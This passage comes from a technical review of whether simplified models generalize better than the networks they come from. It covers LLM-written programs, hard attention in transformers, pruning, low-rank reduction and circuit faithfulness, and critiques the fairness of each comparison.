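Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should test programs on problems that require a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which are hard for networks to learn. Their example is a maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works well. A language model wrote candidate programs, and an evolutionary search called FunSearch repeatedly improved the best ones. After 21 rounds it found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that uses a queue to explore all cells one step away, then two steps away, and so on. The program had a perfect score on mazes of 20 by 20 and 100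 by 100 cells, while a recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11.

This comparison is not fair either. The paper introduces the problem with an agent that senses only the cells around it, but the language model's prompt included instructions for reading the positions of every wall and the goal, and the winning program uses both. Finding the shortest path on a full map is a standard exercise, while an agent that senses only nearby cells has to explore. The network also failed on mazes of the training size, so its low score on larger ones is weak evidence about generalization.

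*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) gives better evidence that such problems are hard for networks. Models trained to find shortest paths did well on unseen maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than in training. Reinforcement learning and extra computation at test time did not fix this. Breadth-first search works for paths of any length.

In the 2026 version of their paper, retitled *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour and colleagues replace the question of whether programs or networks generalize better with two conditions. A kind of policy can generalize if it can express a general solution and the training method can find that solution. They argue that both programs and networks met the first condition on the older benchmarks, and that the changes to reward and inputs helped the networks meet the second. This is convincing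 for racing and most of Karel. The parking networks still don't meet the second condition, since even those with perfect training results didn't generalize.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write a control program directly, without a neural policy to imitate. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had one write Python programs to play Flappy Bird, a game where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. The model revised each program after seeing how the program had played. The researchers then tested three finished programs under eight changes to the game, such as different gravity or faster pipes.

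Without adjustment, all three survived the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game increase in gravity and narrower gaps. In five cases where an unchanged program failed, Ahmed and colleagues refitted its constants to the changed game, which restored full survival in three and helped in the other two. Refitting did not work for reversed gravity, because that needs a program with a different structure.

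The experiment shows that a program can still work after a large shift, but not that it handles the shift better than a network. Ahmed and colleagues report results for a trained network only on the original game, where it also played well after about 93 times as many steps of practice. The programs also received a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so someone had already removed most of the irrelevant detail.

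A language model also brings knowledge from its own training. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) found that programs written by a language model matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method in 15 of 19 environments, though not on simulated robots that need fine control of their joints. In one case the model had reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so they switched to a maze of their own. Such prior knowledge could also invalidate a test of generalization, because an environment that is new to the network may be familiar to the language model.

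In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models chose all the weights of small neural policies from a description of the task, with no training on examples. Four of six policies written for a vehicle with two transport jobs also completed three jobs with probability 1. Gross computed this probability exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs. The tasks were small, but these four networks held a rule that worked beyond the case they were written for.

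## Simplifying the attention of a transformer

Simplifying a transformer can make it generalize worse or better, depending on what the simplification removes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets and then simplified the attention in each model's second layer. When they kept only the main directions of variation there, the models did worse on unfamiliar sentences. When they forced the attention to pick a single bracket, the models did slightly better on deeply nested sentences.

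### Keys, queries and weights

Attention is the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head (one unit of this kind) computes three lists of numbers. The query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what the token can be found by, and the value holds the information to pass on. To process a token, the head multiplies its query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives every token j a score sⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

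weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sₖ), summed over all tokens k

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted in this way.

Soft attention gives every token some weight, however low its score, while hard or one-hot attention gives all the weight to the token with the highest score. The two can differ a lot on long inputs. If one token scores 5 points above the others, which all tie, soft attention gives it 94% of the weight when there are 10 others, 60% when there are 100 and 13% when there are 1,000.

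### The bracket task

Friedman and colleagues used sentences made of 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Each network reads a sentence from left to right and predicts the next bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". They scored the networks on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets, so copying a recent bracket wouldn't be enough.

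Two layers of attention can solve this task with an algorithm other researchers had written by hand. The first layer spreads its attention over the whole sentence to compute the current depth, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at that depth. In "( [ ]" the depth goes 1, 2, 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the answer is ")". The trained networks, which had two layers with one head each, seemed to have learned something close to this algorithm.

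The training set had 200,000 sentences. A sentence's pattern is the order of its opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so "( [ ] )" and "{ ( ) }" have the same pattern. One test set had patterns from the training data with different bracket types, another had new patterns, and a third had deeper nesting than in training, up to 20 levels.

### Three ways to simplify the second layer

Friedman and colleagues used three simplifications. The first projected the keys and queries onto their main directions of variation, computed from 1,000 training sentences. The second, clustering, replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres, much as Wang and colleagues did with the states of recurrent networks. The third was one-hot attention.

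Projection and clustering are data-dependent, whereas one-hot attention applies the same rule whatever sentences the researcher has collected. None of the three involved refitting the network afterwards.

| Test set | Accuracy of original network | Keys and queries cut to 4 directions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 100% | Nearly 100% agreement | Close agreement |
| New patterns | Nearly 100% | Much lower agreement | Close agreement |
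| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Much lower agreement | Less agreement, slightly higher accuracy |

### What projection throws away

The keys and queries had 32 dimensions, but four were enough for familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original network was almost always right, so nearly every disagreement was a mistake by the simplified version. Clustering also led to mistakes on new patterns.

The simplified versions made systematic mistakes. They kept one of the strongest directions, which encodes whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but represented the exact depth less precisely. When they attended to the wrong position, it was usually an even number of places from the right one. A version with eight directions often failed at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original network succeeded.

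The drop on new patterns is a failure on ordinary inputs, though Friedman and colleagues present it as a failure to generalize. Their "in-distribution" test set, which has familiar patterns, contains no sentence longer than 30 tokens, while the training sentences are typically much longer. They also tested fresh sentences from the same source as the training data. Almost all of these had new patterns, because the number of possible patterns grows so quickly with length, and the results were nearly identical to those on longer sentences with new patterns. By the usual definition, the four-direction version failed in-distribution, and a standard held-out test would have shown this. Only the test with deeper nesting is clearly out-of-distribution.

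The 1,000 training sentences were typical of the sentences on which the simplified version failed, which makes the result more informative about projection. The training sentences contained the information the simplified version needed, but projection discarded it because it lay in directions with too little variance. A better sample might have fixed the problem if the directions had come from sentences without the relevant structure.

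The sample contained no nesting deeper than 10, so it could also be to blame at those depths. Friedman and colleagues suggest that adding deeper sentences might help, at least for clustering. That would be reasonable for someone who wants a faithful description of the network, but it would make a comparison of generalization unfair to the network.

### Variation is a poor guide to importance

Suppose a network stores two facts, one as +10 or −10 along one direction and the other as +1 or −1 along another. If all four combinations are equally common, the first direction accounts for 99% of the variance (100 out of 101). A researcher who keeps only that direction explains 99% of the variance but loses the second fact completely.

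Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that trained networks do store facts this unevenly. They trained a simple network without attention to give two answers about lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, and both were equally important to its task, but the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer.

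The researchers then kept only the directions of greatest variation. With two directions, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard answer stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Removing the top directions instead reduced accuracy less on the hard answer than on the easy one.

How much variance an answer took up depended on details of training that had little to do with what the network could do. Answers took up more if the network learned them earlier or if they came up more often in the data. Training on the hard answer first narrowed the gap between the hard and easy answers but didn't close it. Easy features didn't always take up more, though. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and one common training method combined with dropout (randomly switching off units during training)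 slightly favoured the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of the bracket results, and it fits them well, because projection blurred the exact depth, which is harder to compute than whether the depth is odd or even. Nobody has shown directly that this happened in the bracket networks. Even if it didn't, the share of variance that a simplified version keeps is a poor guide to how well it will generalize. Tan and colleagues' compression of three layers in a language model, described earlier, selected directions in the same way, so it runs the same risk.

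### Why hard attention helped with depth

One-hot attention agreed closely with the original network except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, averaged over three networks trained from different seeds. The gain was largest at the greatest depths and on brackets where the original network gave its highest weight to the right position.

The original network could give the right bracket the most attention and still give the wrong answer, because it also attended to other brackets. Suppose it gives 40% of its weight to the correct "[" and a total of 45% to several instances of "(". The average then looks more like "(" than "[", and the network may predict ")". One-hot attention gives "[" all the weight. The original network probably spread its attention more on deeper sentences because it represented unfamiliar depths less distinctly, so the right bracket's score stood out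 less.

One-hot attention helps only where the right bracket already has the highest score. If the wrong bracket scores highest, one-hot attention makes the result worse by removing any weight the right one had. Rounding the states of a recurrent network has the same limitation.

Hard attention also suits the second layer because that layer has to pick one bracket. The first layer has to count all the brackets so far, which it couldn't do if it attended to only one. So data-independent simplifications don't work in general. This one worked because it was applied to the layer where the task's algorithm requires picking a single bracket.

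### A copying head in code

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions. They compressed the keys and queries of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They tested this on new Java functions with familiar nesting, on more deeply nested Java, and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

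Agreement was consistently lower on the unseen languages than on Java, but it was no lower on more deeply nested Java. In real code, nearby text often makes the type of a closing bracket clear, which may be why precise attention mattered less there than in the artificial bracket sentences.

The biggest loss came from simplifying an induction head, a type of attention head that is common in language models and helps with copying. If a variable called "maxCount" has appeared before and the network has just read "maxC", the head attends to what followed "maxC" the last time. With this head cut from 64 dimensions to 16, the network's predictions for repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on an unseen language. The gap between Java and other languages was smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which depend more on local context.

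These figures cover only characters that the original network predicted correctly. Every disagreement is therefore an error by the simplified version, and any character that only the simplified version predicted correctly is left out. The figures are good evidence that compression damages copying more in unfamiliar languages, but they don't show how the overall accuracies compare.

The gap also varies with the task. On SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "turn thrice" that a network must translate into commands, Friedman and colleagues found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and a small one when the sequences were longer than those in training.

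### Sharpening attention on longer inputs

Attention must spread out more as inputs grow. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token out of n can get more than e^δ / n of the weight. It also proves that any transformer with a fixed vocabulary has such a limit on its scores, if its attention covers the whole input. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the average δ across heads was 5.69 on an input of about 4,000 tokens. In a head with that spread, no token can get more than about 7% of the weight.

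A network with one attention head was trained on sets of at most 16 items to find the item with the highest priority and report its class. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items and 22.6% on sets of 4,096, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Sharpening the attention according to how spread out it was, without changing the network's weights, raised accuracy on the larger sets only to 24.9%.

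Fully hard attention can do much better than this. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tests it in networks that score pairs of items. In one test, based on the card game SET, a network must determine whether two cards on the table complete a set with a third card in hand. Networks trained on tables of 8 cards were right 72.0% of the time on tables of 364 with soft attention, and 99.8% of the time with hard attention and the same weights. Multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8, which makes soft attention progressively harder, gave 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. Another network was used to find the highest priority in a set by counting, for each item, the rivals that outrank it. On sets of 4,096 items, its accuracy was 42% with a soft count and at least 99.96% with a hard one, again without retraining.

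These gains are much larger than those in the bracket experiment, and they clearly show a simplified version generalizing better than its original network. Mohsenvand also shows when simplification fails. An ordinary softmax network, trained to find the highest priority, got only 36.3% with hard attention on 4,096 items. Its scores included a small bonus or penalty for each class, equal to a few thousandths of the range of priorities. If 16 items are spread evenly over that range, neighbours are about 6% of the range apart, so this adjustment hardly matters. With 4,096 items they are about 0.02% apart, so the adjustment often changes which item ranks first, and sharpening the attention can't correct the ranking.

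Veličković and colleagues argued that hard attention would reduce a trained transformer's accuracy for this sort of reason. That seems too pessimistic here, since 36.3% is better than the 22.6% they measured with soft attention, although the two figures come from different networks.

The pessimism looks more justified in a full language model. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions whose answers were hidden among distracting passages. Sharpening the model's attention made its answers worse at every proportion of difficult distractors. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to work with attention of ordinary sharpness. Some of its heads may also need to average over many tokens, as the first layer of the bracket networks does. Sharpening every head would then make the answers worse even if it helped a few heads.

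Training a model with sharper attention works better than adding it later. Veličković and colleagues found that their adjustment helped Gemma 2B on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks when they also used it during fine-tuning. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by s log n, where s is learned and n is the number of tokens. A token that scores Δ higher than a competitor then gets n^(sΔ) times its weight. If sΔ is above 1, this ratio grows faster than the number of competitors. Models trained this way from the start generalized best to longer inputs, while switching an already trained model to this formula gave some improvement. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, also treats such scaling as a remedy for fading attention. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports that normalizing the output of each attention block may help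 too.

A network trained with one of these methods is the natural control for the claim that a hard-attention version generalizes better. Friedman and colleagues used only standard softmax, so some or all of the hard-attention version's small advantage on deeply nested brackets might disappear against a better-trained network.

### From attention to a whole program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate an entire small transformer into a program, using a language whose instructions mirror the transformer's own operations. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation has about 16 million lines. They then reduce it to three lines by deleting every line they can while keeping the program's answers close to the network's, and by replacing learned tables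 of numbers with simple rules where possible.

One of their programs checks brackets of a single type, nested up to four deep. It uses perfectly even attention, which gives the share of tokens that are opening brackets, closing brackets or the marker at the start. Since there is only one start marker, the program can recover the depth from these shares:

depth = (share of opening − share of closing) / share of start marker

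After "( (", the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the depth is 2. The program allows another opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if it is above 0, and the end of the string if it is 0. The program would not work with hard attention.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs across this whole range. For networks that generalized to longer inputs, extraction worked on all eight algorithmic tasks that had such networks and on 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on the three tasks and three languages where no network generalized. However, when they retrained one task's network from ten seeds, two of the resulting networks could be turned into programs even though none of the ten generalized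 well.

The method works mostly on networks that already generalize, so a program can't improve on them much. The bracket network above was right on 98.3% of the longest inputs, so its program could gain at most 1.7 percentage points there. The same should be true of *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts programs from a transformer variant built to be discrete.

A program might improve more on networks that fail on long inputs. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly beyond 100, and looked for programs that needed to match them only up to 50. They found such programs for three of the six. The programs no longer matched the networks on longer inputs, so Huang and colleagues set them aside as useless for explaining why the networks fail. They report how often the programs agree with the networks but not how often the programs are right.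 Five of the six networks got none of the longest inputs right, so a program for one of those five that got even a few right would generalize better than its network.

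## Removing weights and components

Researchers can also simplify a trained network by deleting parts of it and leaving the rest unchanged. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer trained to add numbers did slightly better when they deleted all but five of the frequencies in its outputs. How well a simplified network does on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the data researchers use to choose which parts to keep.

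### Three ways to delete

Pruning removes weights, neurons or attention heads. A mask is a list with a 1 for each part that stays and a 0 for each part that is removed. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the parts with the smallest weights. Other methods freeze the weights and learn the mask by gradient descent. Many methods then train the remaining weights, so the result is no longer simply a part of the original network.

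Low-rank reduction works on a whole table of weights, called a matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of components, each of which is one column multiplied by one row. Researchers keep the largest components and drop the rest. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but ten components need only about 20,000 numbers.

Circuit extraction keeps the components that carry out one behaviour and ablates the rest. The circuit only has to perform that behaviour, whereas a pruned network usually has to do everything the original did.

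### Why compression can lower error on new data

Training minimizes a network's error on the training data, so compressing the network normally raises that error. The network's error on new data from the same source is its training error plus a gap that reflects overfitting. Bu, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression*, showed that compression can lower the error on new data by shrinking this gap more than it raises the training error.

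Suppose that the compressed model keeps an amount of information R about the original weights. After training on n examples, the average gap is then at most

√(2σ²R / n)

where σ measures how much the loss varies between examples. Keeping a quarter of the information halves this limit. Training error rises as R falls, so some intermediate amount of compression may be best.

Lowering the limit on the gap doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, but for linear regression, Bu and colleagues could calculate the original model's gap exactly. With 50 weights and 100 training examples, their formula gives a gap of 1.52 times the variance of the noise in the data. With 1,000 examples, the gap is only 0.10 times that variance, so compression can reduce it by far less. They also report an improvement for a neural network on handwritten digits.

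This fits Towell and Shavlik's finding that better training removed most of the advantage of their DNA rules. Bu and colleagues' result, like classical learning theory, covers only in-distribution data.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

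The network got every training pair right early on but did poorly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

The trained network adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a as the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps.

1. The first layer of weights turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
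2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies. Each cosine is 1 when c is the right answer.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would barely separate the right answer from the others. With only k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

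To check this account, they deleted different parts of the network's calculation and measured the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer.

| Parts kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten directions in the MLP layer that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Only the five frequencies in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
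| Everything in the MLP layer except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that carry them raised the loss above 4.73, the loss from guessing. This is very good evidence that Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm the network uses.

This result is weaker evidence that simplification improves generalization. The whole network already gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998, so simplifying it increased its confidence but hardly ever turned a wrong answer into a right one. The test pairs also came from the same source as the training pairs.

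### Before the network finishes learning

The simplification may have been more helpful earlier in training, when the network still failed on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues tracked two measures throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in the outputs. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when they delete only those five.

| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
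|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls sharply |

At first the network memorizes the training pairs without using the key frequencies. It then builds the general method alongside the memorized answers, which still interfere on new pairs. In the last phase, the memorized answers disappear and test loss falls.

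During the middle phase, deleting the other frequencies might have produced a network that generalized much better than the whole one. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep only because they had looked at the finished network.

The restricted loss also has an unusual advantage. Nanda and colleagues computed the outputs for all 12,769 pairs before separating the frequencies, so the simplified output for one test pair depends on the outputs for every other pair, including the training pairs that the network had memorized. Keeping ten directions in the MLP layer avoids this dependence because it works on one pair at a time, but it cut the final loss by only half.

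Longer training removes the unneeded frequencies anyway, because weight decay, a form of regularization, pushes all weights towards zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes weight decay as pruning these frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularization. For this task, then, the control of training the network better is enough to make the whole network almost perfect.

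### Six neurons out of a thousand

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar change in which neurons matter. They trained networks with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to take 40 inputs, each +1 or −1, and output the product of three of them. The networks had to learn which three from 1,000 training examples.

To find out how many neurons a network was using, Merrill and colleagues deleted as many as they could without changing any of the network's answers, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights. Before grokking, they had to keep a large share of the neurons. Afterwards, six were enough in three of the five training runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons can solve the problem with one for each combination of the three inputs, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six.

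One explanation of grokking is that a dense subnetwork, which generalizes poorly, competes with a sparse one, which generalizes well. The weights of the sparse subnetwork grow quickly just before grokking, while the other weights shrink.

The pruned network gives the same answers as the whole one by construction, so it cannot be more accurate on the inputs used for pruning. Showing that a part generalizes better than the whole would require isolating the six or eight neurons before grokking and measuring their accuracy. Merrill and colleagues measured how often those neurons agreed with the whole network at each stage, but not how accurate they were.

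The name "memorizing" is also a little too strong for the dense subnetwork. In a separate experiment on addition, a transformer did better than chance on new pairs even before grokking. Its accuracy matched what it would get by memorizing the training pairs and treating a + b and b + a as the same.

### Looking for a subnetwork without the shortcut

Memorized answers don't help on new inputs, so weight decay can remove them. A shortcut is harder to remove because it works on all data from the same source. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network that relies on a shortcut still contains a subnetwork that doesn't.

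Zhang and colleagues trained networks to recognize digits in images where colour also predicted the digit. They then froze the weights and learned a mask to find a subnetwork, which generalized better than the full network when the colours no longer matched. But they learned the mask on data from the same distribution as the out-of-distribution test. In their slides, they call this an "oracle" because it uses information that the original network was not trained on.

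The experiment therefore shows that the useful features were still in the network, but not that someone with only the original training data could have found them. With 1,000 neurons there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, so a mask contains a lot of information, and learning one is a kind of training.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a practical method, which searches for a mask and then retrains the chosen subnetwork from its original starting weights. This produces a new network whose structure comes from the old one, so if it generalizes better, the improvement is partly due to the retraining.

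The search can also fail when the original network has learned only the shortcut. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tried the method on images made of two parts, where the simpler part predicted every training label. The original network learned to ignore the other part completely, and the subnetworks did no better than random once the simpler part stopped being informative. The method needs some training examples on which the shortcut fails. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) relies mainly on such minority examples to find an unbiased subnetwork from biased data alone.

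### What the mask learns from

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate some of these effects. Its method also freezes the weights and learns which neurons or filters to keep. It uses only the original training data, but adds a label to each image that identifies the shortcut, such as the background colour.

The method uses the labels to give much more weight to the exceptions, the images whose colour doesn't match their digit. If there are ten digits and 99.7% of the training images have the matching colour, each exception counts about 3,000 times as much as an ordinary image. The method also penalizes a subnetwork if another classifier can easily read the colour from the subnetwork's internal activity.

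The table gives accuracy on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. For the digits, De Moura Matos and colleagues also used an unbiased validation set to pick the best mask. For the everyday objects, where the shortcut was a type of image corruption, they used the last mask.

| Task | Training images that fit the shortcut | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
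| Digits | 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% |
| Objects | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| Objects | 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% |
| Objects | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Objects | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% |

The gains are large until exceptions become too rare in the object images. The 23.1% is an average of three runs that varied widely, so the method had become unreliable there.

De Moura Matos and colleagues compared this with simpler pruning on the digits with a 99% shortcut. Magnitude pruning never did better than the whole network, and random pruning quickly made it worse, so removing parts is not enough to remove the shortcut. A learned mask scored 91.9% without the extra weight on exceptions or the penalty, and 96.0% with the extra weight alone. Most of the improvement came from using information about which images were exceptions.

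The choice of validation data mattered even more on a text task. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize toxic comments and then pruned it. The shortcut was whether a comment mentioned a sensitive topic. On the group of comments where each model did worst, the whole network was right 59.6% of the time. Using the last mask raised this to 67.9%, and using the mask that did best on a validation set raised it to 80.4%.

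A fair comparison would give the whole network the same labels and validation set as the subnetwork. On the digits with a 99.7% shortcut, one method that trained the whole network to avoid the shortcut reached 97.3%, compared with 90.8% for the subnetwork. On the objects with a 95% or 98% shortcut, the subnetwork beat all five other methods. Pruning can therefore be a competitive way to use information about a shortcut.

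Researchers who do not know the shortcut can still guess which examples are exceptions to it. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a second network very briefly on photographs of faces, assuming that it would learn the shortcut first, and used its predictions in place of the missing labels. The resulting subnetwork scored 87.5% at recognizing hair colour, compared with 76.5% for the whole network. Without a validation set to pick the mask, it scored 85.1%, their strongest result for someone who has only biased data. These scores are averages of the best three runs.

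### When the mask only copies the network

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then searched for masks that kept only some of the attention heads and MLP layers but still reproduced the whole network's predictions. The search used no information about shortcuts or unfamiliar sentences.

The out-of-distribution test contained pairs of sentences that share many words, but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor". A network that relies only on shared words gets these pairs wrong.

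Bhaskar and colleagues pruned half of the heads and layers, 12 times with different random seeds. All 12 subnetworks were within about 3 percentage points of the whole network on familiar data, but they differed greatly on the unfamiliar pairs. Here are two of them:

| Type of sentence pair | Whole network | Subnetwork 5 | Subnetwork 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 86.7% | 19.5% | 41.4% |
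| First sentence has an "if" clause | 33.0% | 50.2% | 18.0% |

Subnetwork 5 scores 17 points higher than the whole network on sentences with "if" and 67 points lower on swapped sentences. Someone who tested it only on sentences with "if" could report that pruning improves generalization. Such cases are easy to find among 12 subnetworks and several kinds of sentence, which is a good reason to specify the shift before testing.

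Overall, pruning made generalization worse. Bhaskar and colleagues found no subnetwork with more than 30% of its parts removed that generalized as well as the whole network. With 70% removed, the subnetworks were still right on 74% to 76% of familiar pairs but failed on almost all the unfamiliar ones. The network seems to have learned the word-matching shortcut first and then added heads that correct it, so pruning tends to keep the shortcut and remove those heads. More generally, pruning can disproportionately reduce accuracy on rare cases.

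Their results do contain one small improvement. Switching off a single head in the eighth layer raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.6 points on all four kinds of unfamiliar pair that they examined most closely, but lowered it by 2.3 points on familiar data. However, the correct answer for all these unfamiliar pairs is that the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a network that predicted "no" more often would also improve on them. Ruling this out would require testing pairs where the correct answer is "yes".

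The contrast with De Moura Matos and colleagues' result on toxic comments comes partly from the searches' different aims. Both studies pruned BERT without changing its weights, but one looked for parts that were right on the exceptions, while the other looked for parts that matched the network on mostly ordinary examples, for which the shortcut is usually enough.

### Dropping the small components

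Low-rank reduction removes part of a weight matrix and doesn't require deciding which neurons or heads matter. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) found that this often improves a language model's benchmark results. Its method, LASER, removes the higher-order components, those with the smaller singular values, from selected weight matrices in a trained model. It needs no further training and adds no parameters.

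LASER's result looks like the opposite of Tan and colleagues' result, in which compressing three layers of a language model made its predictions worse. But their compression depended on the layers' activity on a sample of text, while LASER works directly on the weights and changes only selected matrices.

Choosing which matrix to reduce, and by how much, still requires data. Suppose a model has 30 layers with six weight matrices each, and a researcher tries five levels of reduction for every matrix. The best of the resulting 900 simplified models may beat the original partly by luck. A fair test would use one set of questions to choose the matrix and level, and another to measure accuracy.

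Better benchmark accuracy also isn't the same as better out-of-distribution generalization. Language models train on so much text that it is often unclear whether or how a benchmark differs from their training data.

### Circuit scores above 100%

Researchers usually look for a circuit that does as well as the whole network, but some circuits do better. The standard example of a circuit is one Kevin Wang and others found in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It identifies indirect objects. For example, after "Anna and Tom arrived at the office, and Tom handed the keys to", the model should predict "Anna". The circuit contains 26 attention heads, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

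A common measure for this task is the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Faithfulness, introduced earlier, is the circuit's average logit difference as a percentage of the whole network's, with the fully ablated network as the zero point. It can exceed 100% when some of the deleted heads lower the logit difference. Suppose the fully ablated network has a difference of 0, the circuit's heads contribute +5, and all the other heads together contribute −2. The whole network then has a difference of 3 and the circuit a difference of 5, so faithfulness is 167%.

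A circuit can score 167% without being right more often than the network. If we compare only the two names, a difference of 3 gives the right one a probability of 95% and a difference of 5 gives it 99%, so both models pick the same name. The averages can also hide failures. A circuit with a difference of +11 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half averages 5, but it picks the wrong name half the time.

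The size of the faithfulness ratio, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the whole network's, is misleading when the network does badly. If the network's logit difference falls from 3 to 0.5 on unfamiliar prompts and the circuit's falls from 5 to 2, faithfulness rises from 167% to 400% even though the circuit has become worse.

Mean ablation can also help the circuit by supplying information about the task. If researchers compute the averages on prompts from the same task, those averages can encode that a name should come next. The circuit then works partly because of this information, and it might fail if researchers used zeros or averages over ordinary text instead.

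### The same circuit on changed prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit on two kinds of prompt where the algorithm in the original explanation should fail. According to that explanation, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and outputs the other one. This should fail, for example, when both names occur twice, because repetition no longer distinguishes them.

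The circuit's logit differences stayed high on both kinds of prompt while the whole model's performance fell, so the circuit clearly outperformed the model. This performance is better evidence than a high score on the original prompts, because the researchers did not choose the circuit for how well it did on the new ones. Most of the circuit's heads also behaved almost exactly as they did on the original prompts.

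This is also a problem for the explanation. The circuit succeeded on prompts where its supposed algorithm should have failed, so either the description of the algorithm is incomplete or the ablation supplies some of the answer. Until someone finds out which, it is hard to predict how the circuit would do on a third kind of prompt.

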